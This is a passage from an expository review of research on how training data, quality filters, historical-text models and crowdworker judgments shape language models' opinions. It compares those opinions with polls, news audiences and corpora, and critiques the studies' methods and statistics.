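Web pages seldom include facts about their authors, but a school newspaper can be linked to a location. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools had published between 2010 and 2019, and matched each school to census and education statistics. The filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas. Its scores did not correspond to ratings of news sources for factual accuracy, to standardised test scores or to literary awards, so they did not seem to reflect merit by any familiar standard.

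Subject and style also affected the scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. That last effect is small, but it is a problem for learning values from the surviving text, because people tend to use the first person when they state a view as their own.

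The school sample covers only schools that used one company's website template, and inferring a student's background from the wealth of a postal district would be the ecological fallacy. The study also measured scores but did not train a model to see whether its opinions changed. Even so, a filter can shift the balance of opinion in a simple way. If students in rich and poor districts write equally often and take opposite sides on a tax, a filter that keeps 60% of the articles from rich districts and 30% of those from poor ones turns an even split into two to one in favor of the rich districts' view. Developers have since used other signs of quality, such as K2-V2's count of copies, and these would need separate tests.

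Gururangan and colleagues also looked at who wrote the books used as models of good text. One widely used collection consisted of 7,185 self-published novels. Books3 was far larger and appears to come from a file of copyrighted e-books that circulated online. Its most prevalent authors, including Danielle Steel and L. Ron Hubbard, were American and British, and many wrote romance, mysteries and children's books. These counts are preliminary because the collections are huge and carry no data about authors. Gururangan and colleagues base the rest of their case that book corpora overrepresent privileged groups on earlier research into publishing, including a 2020 survey in which Black people made up 5% of the American industry.

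### Bestsellers by decade

Bestseller lists partly avoid the one-copy problem because they identify books that many people bought. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) sorted 593 popular novels published between 1950 and 2019, mostly from the lists in *Publishers Weekly*, by decade. They then trained a separate copy of each of three existing language models on each decade's novels, which produced 21 copies. Each copy completed prompts such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times per prompt. GPT-4 sorted the completions by the gender, race, religion or sexual orientation of the person described, and got 92% right in a check on 50 cases.

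Results for four of the prompts, from the copies of Llama 3 70B, show what Madhusudan and colleagues mean by a time capsule:

| Novels from | CEO is a woman | Engaged woman has a same-sex partner | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
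| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues link the increase in female CEOs in the 1990s to third-wave feminism, and the increase in Muslim vandals in the 2000s to the attacks of September 2001. The numbers are too small to date changes that precisely. The first increase is from two completions to six. The second is from 13 to 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The 1980s figure, 36%, was also almost as high as the 2000s figure. The rise over the whole period, from 11 completions to 24, is harder to explain by chance, and Madhusudan and colleagues report that their trends hold across all three models.

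It is less clear how much of any single figure comes from the books. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the novels drive the results, since all three models came to associate nurses with women and CEOs with men. But the models differed considerably after training on the same novels. Averaged over the decades, the top student in a physics class was a woman in 47% of Gemini's completions, 34% of Llama's and 15% of Mixtral's. The 1950s figure for CEOs, 8%, is even harder to trace to the novels. The term "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s novels, so Madhusudan and colleagues could not apply an older method to it, which measures how closely words are associated within a corpus. They count it as an advantage that their own method still produces a figure. However, that figure does not show whether the model generalised from the novels' bosses and factory owners or drew on the modern text from its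 original training.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that further training on period prose let a modern model fool an automated judge, but people could still tell its writing from authentic text. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on period text from the start.

Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish authors' personal views from the attitudes of society, and that the two may differ. A novelist who made every executive a man in 1955 may have been describing the companies of the time fairly accurately, and may have thought the situation absurd. People may have bought the novel for its plot. Madhusudan and colleagues recommend the method as a source of hypotheses for historians and social scientists, and it may work well for that, since few people would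 have thought to look for the fall in Black mathematicians from 28% to 6%.

### A model that stops in 1930

Several groups have trained models from scratch on only old text. One of the largest is Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen invites readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". Some psychologists hope to use such models in place of experimental subjects who are no longer alive.

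In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study living people instead. Most people believe morals have declined, although repeated surveys suggest that people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable. The researchers asked 240 adults in the United States and Britain to rate, from 1 to 7, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then randomly assigned 121 participants to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model and tried to predict how it would judge four situations, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Afterwards, they answered the first questions again.

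Before the session, the Talkie group rated people today 0.80 points lower than people 100 years ago. Afterwards, it rated people today 0.07 points higher. In the GPT-5.5 group, the gap barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.54 points. The difference between the two groups' changes was 0.79 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15. Nearly all of this difference came from lower ratings of people 100 years ago, which fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group, while ratings of people today stayed about the same.

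A conversation with Talkie changes what people believe about 1930, at least for a few minutes, but the new belief may not be more accurate. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, including interracial marriage, contraception and the death penalty, and Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve situations in the pool. Many participants also used the free conversation to ask Talkie about women, race and homosexuality. Yakura and colleagues suggest that Talkie's answers on those subjects may have led these participants to lower their estimate of how much people valued kindness. Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.5 is larger and more capable than Talkie and writes in a different style. Talkie's developers also released a model of the same design trained on modern web text, which would be a closer control.

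Participants also saw less variety than the model produced. For each situation, Yakura and colleagues drew 25 answers from each model and picked one, usually from the majority side, as the answer to predict. The answers on euthanasia and on hitting children were split, but participants given those items still had to guess a single verdict.

Yakura and colleagues write that nobody should treat such a model as a person sampled from a historical population. Only some people could write, fewer could publish, and libraries and archives kept only part of what they published. Digitisation then selected from that, scanning errors damaged some of it, and developers chose what to train on. These stages strongly favour literate people with ties to institutions. They call the result a "generative extension of what was written and preserved". Participants had learned from the study's briefing that the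 model was trained on old text. Yet their new ratings were of *people* 100 years ago, and many of them apparently still took the model as evidence about the population.

Talkie's training text is also an uneven sample of its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions drawn from English texts of 1831 to 1930. When asked to write in the style of a given date, the chat version of Talkie produced text that a dating program placed about 13 years too late on average. Underwood and colleagues find this unsurprising, since publishers brought out more books as the period went on, and Talkie's training text probably includes more from the later decades. Publishing more gives a decade more weight in the training text, just as it gives Sinclair more weight than a novelist with one book.

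### What could check a claim about past opinion

The best argument for these methods is that the alternatives are worse. Gallup's polls begin in 1935 and the American General Social Survey in 1972, so most of history has no opinion surveys. Researchers can't put new questions to archives. They can question elderly witnesses, but those witnesses have lived through everything since, and instructing a modern model to forget later events doesn't work reliably. Flawed methods may still be useful if their errors are known, but finding those errors requires some record to compare the results with.

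Underwood and colleagues have gone furthest in comparing models' answers with other old text. Each of their questions specifies whose voice the answer should be in. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as Baman Das Basu, a nationalist historian, would have answered in 1922. Basu's answer was that Indians had started it before Macaulay. One of the wrong answers is a real passage from an 1882 colonial government report, which gives Macaulay the decisive role. Both texts come from the period, so a model could not choose between them just by knowing what people thought then. When Underwood and colleagues kept the questions but specified the wrong voices, GPT-5.4's score on writing tasks fell from 68 to 54. The best model, GPT-5.6, scored about 72 on a scale where real passages from the period average 90. Talkie scored 33, although it did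 best on a separate test of how much probability each model gave to the authentic answers.

A test of this kind can show that a model writes as a certain sort of author would have. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) says that comparison with the surviving record is unavoidable, despite its gaps, and recommends that experts choose sources with the widest range of perspectives. Underwood and colleagues looked for such sources and included the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English books printed in Bombay and Tokyo. These sources widen the range of views but don't show how many people held each one. The researchers acknowledge that published writing mostly records the experience of elites, and that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need another benchmark, which would be very hard to build. *What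 Do Historical Language Models Model?* separates claims about texts, public discourse and populations, and holds that historical models capture the structure of surviving archives rather than past minds.

A claim about a population has to be checked against something that counts people, such as a poll. Yakura and colleagues took eight of their twelve situations from Gallup questions, the earliest from the 1930s and the latest from 1969, and Talkie sided with the majority on five of the eight. Random guessing would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls also came later than Talkie's training text, some by decades, so even a perfect score would have been hard to interpret. Yakura and colleagues describe the result only as evidence about the model's voice. A more demanding test is feasible, since 41 questions survived their screening. If a model really did side with the majority on three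 questions in four, about two dozen independent questions would usually be enough to distinguish it from random guessing.

Matching majorities would still be weak evidence, since a model could side with the majority every time and be 30 points off on its size. A stronger test would be to train a model on text up to 1950 and compare its full distribution of answers with polls from the late 1940s. The developers would first have to remove every newspaper report of those polls from the training text, or the model might repeat them. Passing would give some reason to trust the model about 1950. Trusting a similar model about 1880 would also require assuming that print was related to private opinion in the same way when far fewer people could publish, and there are no polls from 1880 to check this.

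Older records also count people, but they rarely include opinions. Referendums record choices, but for a long time most women could not vote in them, and a vote on closing saloons may reflect views on taxes or immigrants as much as on drink. Petitions list supporters but not the people who refused to sign. A census can show how many wives had paid jobs, but not how many of their neighbours approved. Trial records preserve the words of people who never wrote anything, but only as answers to a lawyer's questions, written down by a clerk. If several of these sources matched a model's answer on a point that its training text did not cover, the match would be real evidence about that point.

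It is easier to check whether a model has learned one person's views than a population's. Yakura and colleagues suggest continuing a model's training on one person's writings up to a certain date, then testing it on what that person wrote later. For someone who left enough text, this would show whether the model had learned their views as they chose to write them down.

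## Web text, model opinions and survey answers

Chatbots learn from the writing of millions of people. Their answers show what most people think only if those answers track the training documents and the documents track the population's opinions. Unless both are true, a chatbot's answer that the government should cap rents doesn't show that most people favour rent caps. Researchers have compared documents with models, and models with polls. They have also tested how well a news outlet's coverage predicts the opinions of its audience.

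### The politics of training documents

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares documents with models from three open families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which have largely separate training text. The researchers took random samples of the documents, excluding code and mathematics, and kept those in English. They also examined OLMo 3's post-training data, because its developers have published it. This data consists of smaller sets of example conversations and ranked answers, used to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

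Two mid-sized language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan vocabulary, agreement with party positions, and what the document emphasised or omitted. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, the document received the left or right label. If they chose opposite sides, one of the two models decided the label.

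| Text | Used to train | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
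| Ranked answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

On 2,923 American news articles that people had rated, the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. It did better on 145 web documents, finding 81% and 89%. Because it misses a larger share of left-leaning text, Ceron and colleagues think they may have underestimated how much of it there is.

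Mistakes about neutral documents could matter more, because neutral documents are so common. The classifier assigned a side to 14% of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on neutral web pages must be lower, since it assigned a side to only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3. But if it wrongly assigned a side to even 2% of neutral pages, those pages would make up nearly a third of the documents it labeled political. The test on web documents included no neutral ones, so it doesn't measure this error.

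As a further check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents they could match to one of 94 popular American outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker support than it appears, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so an even spread of documents across outlets would give almost the same result. The researchers also say they restricted the check to documents that the classifier had already put on one side.

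They also group documents by origin only in the outlet check, and there they group them by website, not by author. Their confidence interval for Dolma 3's ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, treats every document as a separate draw, which is reasonable for estimating the text share but doesn't show how many people wrote the text. The sample contains 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. If 5,000 people had written the first set and 8,000 the second, most of the political authors would be on the right, but the ratio would still be 1.8. The labels also don't separate quoted views from the author's own.

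### What a correlation over eight issues supports

Ceron and colleagues then compared text and models on eight policies, including expanded welfare, restrictive migration and free-market economics. GPT-5.4 mini labelled whether documents supported or opposed each policy. Against 200 hand-labelled documents, its precision averaged 78% and its recall 84%. With S documents in support and O opposed, the stance of a corpus is

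stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the Pile, 1,061 documents support stronger environmental protection and 313 oppose it, so the stance is (1,061 − 313)/(1,061 + 313), or 0.54. On free-market economics, 611 support and 1,680 oppose, so the stance is −0.47.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, for example, counts as support for expanded welfare. They put each statement in six wordings, some of them reversed, combined these with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1, so a model that changes its answer with the wording scores near 0.

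Across seven pairings of a model with its training text, the correlation between the model's stances and those in the text averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 in the five pairings for versions of OLMo 3, and was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia often failed to give a usable answer, and the confidence interval for its correlation, from −0.09 to 0.93, includes zero.

Each correlation is calculated from eight points, so even Falcon's 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Averaging over the seven pairings adds little certainty, because five involve the same family of models and all use the same eight issues.

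The issues also fall into two blocks, since the left generally supports four of the policies and the right supports the other four. Suppose a corpus has an average stance of 0.4 on the left's four policies and −0.4 on the right's, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each block, and a model averages 0.6 and −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is then about 0.89 even if the model's stances are unrelated to the text's within each block. The Pile's stances have roughly this spread. A correlation of 0.88 could therefore mean little more than that the text and the model both lean left, which would be a single point of agreement rather than eight separate ones. "Law and order" provides some sign of a finer match, because it produces only a weak stance in most of the corpora and most of the models.

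The correlation also cannot show that a model got its politics from its own corpus, because the pretraining corpora are so similar. Their average correlation is 0.96, although their developers used different quality filters. RefinedWeb, which Falcon was trained on, correlates at 0.997 with the Pile, so Falcon's stances must correlate at about 0.84 or more with the Pile, which is another model's training text.

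Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If a corpus has stances of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 on three policies and a model has stances of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the correlation is perfect, but the model supports the third policy and most of the text opposes it. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a view in 60% of documents will appear in 60% of answers.

Ceron and colleagues claim only an association, not a cause. Establishing a cause would require training the same model on altered text and checking whether its answers changed. Pretraining is a likely source of the model's political leaning, since OLMo 3 already correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 before any assistant training. Models seem to share the general political direction of their training documents, but this evidence is too coarse to show much more.

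### Putting a model's answers beside a poll

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way to compare a model with a population. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls and thousands of Americans' answers to each poll. An *opinion distribution* is the share that each answer to a question receives. For the public, the researchers calculated it with Pew's survey weights, which correct for groups over- or underrepresented among respondents. For a model, they used the probabilities it assigned to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token.

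The answers usually have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", and being one step off is a smaller error than being three steps off. Santurkar and colleagues therefore measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, and the alignment over a set of questions is

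alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − distance / (N − 1) ]

Suppose a poll asks people how much they worry about crime, and 40% answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model gives the same options 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The public's running totals over the first three options are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 10%, 30% and 60%. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to a distance of 1.0. The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so the alignment is 1 − 1.0/3, or about 0.67.

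Other sets of answers to this question show how to read such a score:

| Model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A model that always picks the public's most common answer scores no better than one that gets the order of the options backwards. A model that spreads its answers evenly beats both, using no information about the public. An alignment of 0.8 is therefore unimpressive on a question like this. A model loses points both for giving a single answer where the public is divided and for favouring the wrong options, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

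Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. Some were base models, which had only gone through pretraining, and others had also gone through tuning with human feedback. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the polls had opinions closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model did. Most models' opinions differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions differ on climate change.

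The researchers also scored each model against particular groups. The table compares davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model tuned with human feedback:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

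The tuned model was closest to liberals and richer people, but it was further from them than the base model was, because on most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any large group of Democrats would give him. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers had collapsed towards the most common ones among liberals and moderates. They noted that its profile resembled that of the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model, few of whom were 65 or older. OpenAI had not published who rated answers for the production models.

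When told which group to imitate, most models moved somewhat closer to that group's opinions on 500 contentious questions, but they still imitated some groups better than others. The *OpinionQA* paper describes its dataset as a probe and warns against optimising for it, since a model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

### What has changed with newer models

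Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared base and tuned versions of the same models, which Santurkar and colleagues could not do systematically with commercial ones. They used 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew poll. In one test, each model gave many answers in its own words, as if an interviewer had asked one person after another, and a second model sorted the answers into Pew's categories. In the other, the model had to state what percentage of people would choose each option. The table converts their average distances to OpinionQA's scale, over the public as a whole and six groups such as Republicans and Protestants:

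| Model | Base version, sampled answers | Tuned version, sampled answers | Tuned version, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.91 |

A model that gave each option 25% would score 0.81. When the tuned models answered as individuals, two of the three did worse than that and the third matched it. They also roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, estimated the percentages well. It is unknown whether a base model of that size would also do better, because the leading companies don't release base versions.

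Newer models therefore have useful information about public opinion, but their own answers are a poor way to extract it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same with GPT-4o on 100 of the OpinionQA questions. They gave it short descriptions of imaginary respondents and, for a sample of them, repeated each question 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times in 57% of the respondent-question pairs. To match Pew's results, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change, compared with 22% when GPT-4o stated the percentages directly.

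The lack of variety extends beyond politics. Jang and colleagues asked the model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. They also had successive versions of OLMo 2 draw at random from distributions stated in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B. The average error rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 after the last stage of post-training.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared GPT-4o mini with a survey of about 60,000 Americans. In 77% of cases across 84 policy questions and 20 groups, the percentages the model stated were closer to the survey results than the answers of individuals it simulated. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much.

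A model that always gives the same answer could still show which side the majority takes. If 60% of the public favoured rent caps and the model always favoured them, it would be wrong about the size of the majority but right about the side. But models often collapse onto an answer favoured by some other group. *OpinionQA* showed this for an old model. More recently, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) ran popular models through the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that compares a voter's views with party positions, and compared the results with the recent Bundestag vote. The models favoured left-leaning parties, larger models most of all, and the language of the questions also changed the results. People also choose parties for their leaders or out of habit, so matching a party's positions isn't the same as voting for it, but it is hard to see how such a model could serve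 as a poll of German voters.

Models can give unanimous answers on issues where no country's population is unanimous. *MillStone* (2025) lists issues on which the models it tested took the "pro" side 100% of the time, including vegetarianism, golf and school vaccine mandates.

Some of these simulations are especially inaccurate about poorer people. According to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 misjudged Chinese opinion on capitalism mainly because it was inaccurate about people with low incomes, who are 43.9% of the population, and people without degrees. Another Chinese model, Qwen2.5, gave the same answer 99.89% of the time when the prompt specified a low income, regardless of the person's other traits. In its review of this literature, *Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes that question wording strongly affects the results,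 and that descriptions of a target group narrow the gaps but don't close them.

### A news outlet and its audience

Text can predict opinion better when researchers know who reads it. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and was trained on Wikipedia and books. They made "media diet models" by further training separate copies of BERT, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR, with an average of 384 articles per outlet.

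The researchers then rewrote poll questions as sentences with a gap, such as one describing the closure of most businesses as "[blank]" for dealing with the outbreak. To estimate what an outlet's coverage had added, they summed the probabilities that the copy trained on that outlet assigned to "necessary" and its synonyms, then divided the total by the probability that the original BERT assigned to "necessary" alone. For example, a total of 0.38 and a BERT probability of 0.19 would give a score of 2.

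The answers came from four Pew surveys in spring 2020, which also asked people for their main source of news. Scores based on an outlet's coverage from the week before correlated at 0.458 with the shares of its audience that chose each answer. The original BERT, which had not been trained on the coverage, reached 0.274. A correlation of 0.458 accounts for only about 21% of the variation, but training on a few hundred articles clearly improved the predictions. Controlling for the audience's age, education, race and gender did not eliminate the result.

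In a regression that included the demographic data, the relation between score and survey answer was stronger when more of the audience paid "very close" attention to news of the virus. It may also be stronger when more of the audience gets its news online. The correlation was 0.54 for the New York Times website, with 59% of the audience getting their news online, and 0.38 for the Fox website, with 22%. The confidence intervals overlap, so that difference could be chance.

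The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with an overall correlation of 0.104. The correlation was 0.376 on questions about how the country's economy had been doing, which people can learn about from newspapers, but negative on questions about their own past finances, which they know about firsthand.

These results are evidence about audiences, because Chu and colleagues had survey answers from audiences but not from journalists. Much of the coverage also reports other people's views. For example, one of the sentences in the Fox coverage that came closest to calling the virus a minor threat was about a poll in which three in ten Americans were not worried, and its writer may have been very worried.

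The match could also have several causes. Readers may adopt the views they read, they may choose an outlet that already agrees with them, or editors may shape coverage to suit their readers. Chu and colleagues discuss the tendency to choose congenial news and stress that their studies do not measure causes. The cause matters little for predicting what an audience thinks, as long as the relation holds. But if an outlet suddenly changed its position, it might lose readers without changing their minds, and the model's predictions would then be wrong.

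Estimating a country's opinions from those of news audiences takes information that isn't in the articles. Suppose 60% of one outlet's audience and 20% of another's think the virus is a minor threat. If the first outlet has 70% of the combined audience, the share of that audience with this view is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If the first outlet publishes only 20% of the articles, weighting by number of articles gives 28%. Both figures leave out people who follow neither outlet. People who post on a forum are at least part of its audience, but they may not be typical of the country. Reddit's users, for example, skew young, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out in discussing OpinionGPT, a model trained further on Reddit text.

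### From a model's answer to a majority

Each study so far tests one link, and the studies use different questions and models. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared training text, models and the public on the same 32 questions, each about a US Supreme Court decision. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question. In one, 53.6% agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. The share was 77.4% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats.

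Xu and colleagues searched five open corpora for documents about each case and used Llama 3 70B to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the decision. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of 80 documents. The researchers then gave every case to eight chat models 30 times, in six wordings.

For two versions of an earlier OLMo, the researchers had the actual training corpus. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. With only 32 questions, the 95% interval around 0.63 is wide, from about 0.36 to 0.80, but well above zero. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the public's answers. Both OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with the main English corpora than with any human group, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how close those corpora are to GPT-4o's training text.

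Some models were exceptions. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public, but this correlation was not significantly stronger than its correlations with the corpora. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a stand-in for its training text and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be noise. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of its corpora. Like Ceron and colleagues, the researchers counted documents without checking how many people had written them.

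Of the three links, only the one from the model to the population fails. Models follow the general direction of their documents, and coverage predicts its audience's opinions moderately well on subjects that people learn about from the news. But a model's view is poor evidence of the majority's view on contested questions. Suppose a model takes the left's side on 95% of the questions where most people agree with the left, and on 85% of those where most people don't. If a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that most people agree with the left on rent caps, hearing the model take the left's side should raise that probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%.

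The user could ask the chatbot what percentage of people favour rent caps. Judging by Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, a strong model's estimate would be much better evidence than its own view. However, the estimate may come more from published polls than from anything the model inferred from people's writing. Gong and colleagues used a survey published in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini's training data run to October of that year, so they acknowledge that its training text may have included summaries of the results. The 2019 poll behind the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 is even older. A stricter test would use questions that pollsters first asked after the model's training data end, on subjects where opinion has changed since then.

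## Crowd judgments presented as what people think

Asking people for moral judgments seems safer than inferring them from a chatbot's opinions. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system trained on 1.7 million such judgments. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict. Mowing the lawn late at night got "It's rude", while doing so in the middle of nowhere got "It's okay". The public sent it more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present Delphi as a model of what people consider right and wrong. Its training judgments came from five existing datasets, together called the Commonsense Norm Bank. All five relied on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

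### One judgment on its way into Delphi

One item in the Norm Bank starts from somebody "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans", which sounds like a Reddit post. It comes from Social Chemistry, the largest of the five datasets. Its situations come from two Reddit forums (one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one for confessions), the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories.

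A crowdworker read the situation and wrote the rule of thumb that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. Jiang and colleagues split the rule into an action and a judgment. They then gave Delphi the action four times, as a statement and as a question, each with and without the original situation, with "It's okay" as the correct answer every time.

The annoyed person described the situation, but the crowdworker wrote the judgment, and the annoyed person may well have disagreed with it. A rule of thumb can state the crowdworker's own view or describe what other people expect, and the training item doesn't show which. It also doesn't identify either person.

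A crowd judgment of an item probably comes from very few people. Social Chemistry, for example, has 292,000 rules and 365,000 sets of labels, which include whether the action in a rule is good, bad or a matter of discretion. If each set is one person's work and every rule has at least one set, then at least three-quarters of the rules have labels from only one person.

The Norm Bank also contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments. About 1.45 million of its items, or 87%, come from those 292,000 rules, an average of about five per rule. Crowdworkers did not write all of the answers. To teach Delphi to reject statements, a program reversed the judgments in the rules. For example, it changed a rule that it's okay to turn down unwanted trips into the claim that doing so is wrong, with "No, it's ok" as the correct answer.

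Another 144,000 items come from Moral Stories, a dataset for which crowdworkers received a norm and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the first action good and the second bad. These labels show which of the two actions a worker was writing, but not whether the worker agreed with the norm.

Training blends this rule with thousands of others, so a user who asks Delphi about changing plans can't trace the answer back to the crowdworker. The answer also doesn't show disagreement among crowdworkers. If 60% of them would call an action rude and 40% would call it fine, a well-trained network should give "rude" a probability of about 60%. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a reply to the first Delphi paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) grant that such a network could approximate a poll of the people who supplied its data. But Delphi's users saw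 only a single verdict, which could be the same whether the probability was 60% or 99%.

### A description or a ruling

Jiang and colleagues say that they only describe morality. They count "people think abandoning babies is bad" as a description and "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescription. But they are inconsistent about whose morality they describe. In one footnote, they say first that the Norm Bank represents the crowdworkers' values, and then that it represents "people's morality and ethics". In the task of accepting or rejecting statements, the right answer depends on whether "general society" agrees. In the limitations section, they say that Delphi mainly reflects the social expectations of the United States in the 21st century. They have no extra data to support the broader claims.

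Delphi's main accuracy figure doesn't show what people think either. The paper reports that Delphi is correct 92.8% of the time, which means that a majority of three crowdworkers found its answer plausible. This is good evidence that Delphi's answers sound reasonable to crowdworkers, but a person can find "It's rude" plausible without sharing the view. The comparison with GPT-3 is also uneven. The paper reports GPT-3 as 60.2% correct, but that is an automatic score for GPT-3 with no examples to learn from. With 30 examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8% when crowdworkers judged its answers.

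Talat and colleagues argue that a system that gives moral verdicts cannot stay descriptive. A moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act, so a machine that produces one for any situation is prescribing, whatever its developers intend. Someone describing a society expects to find conflicting judgments, but a set of rules that both permits and forbids the same act is useless as guidance.

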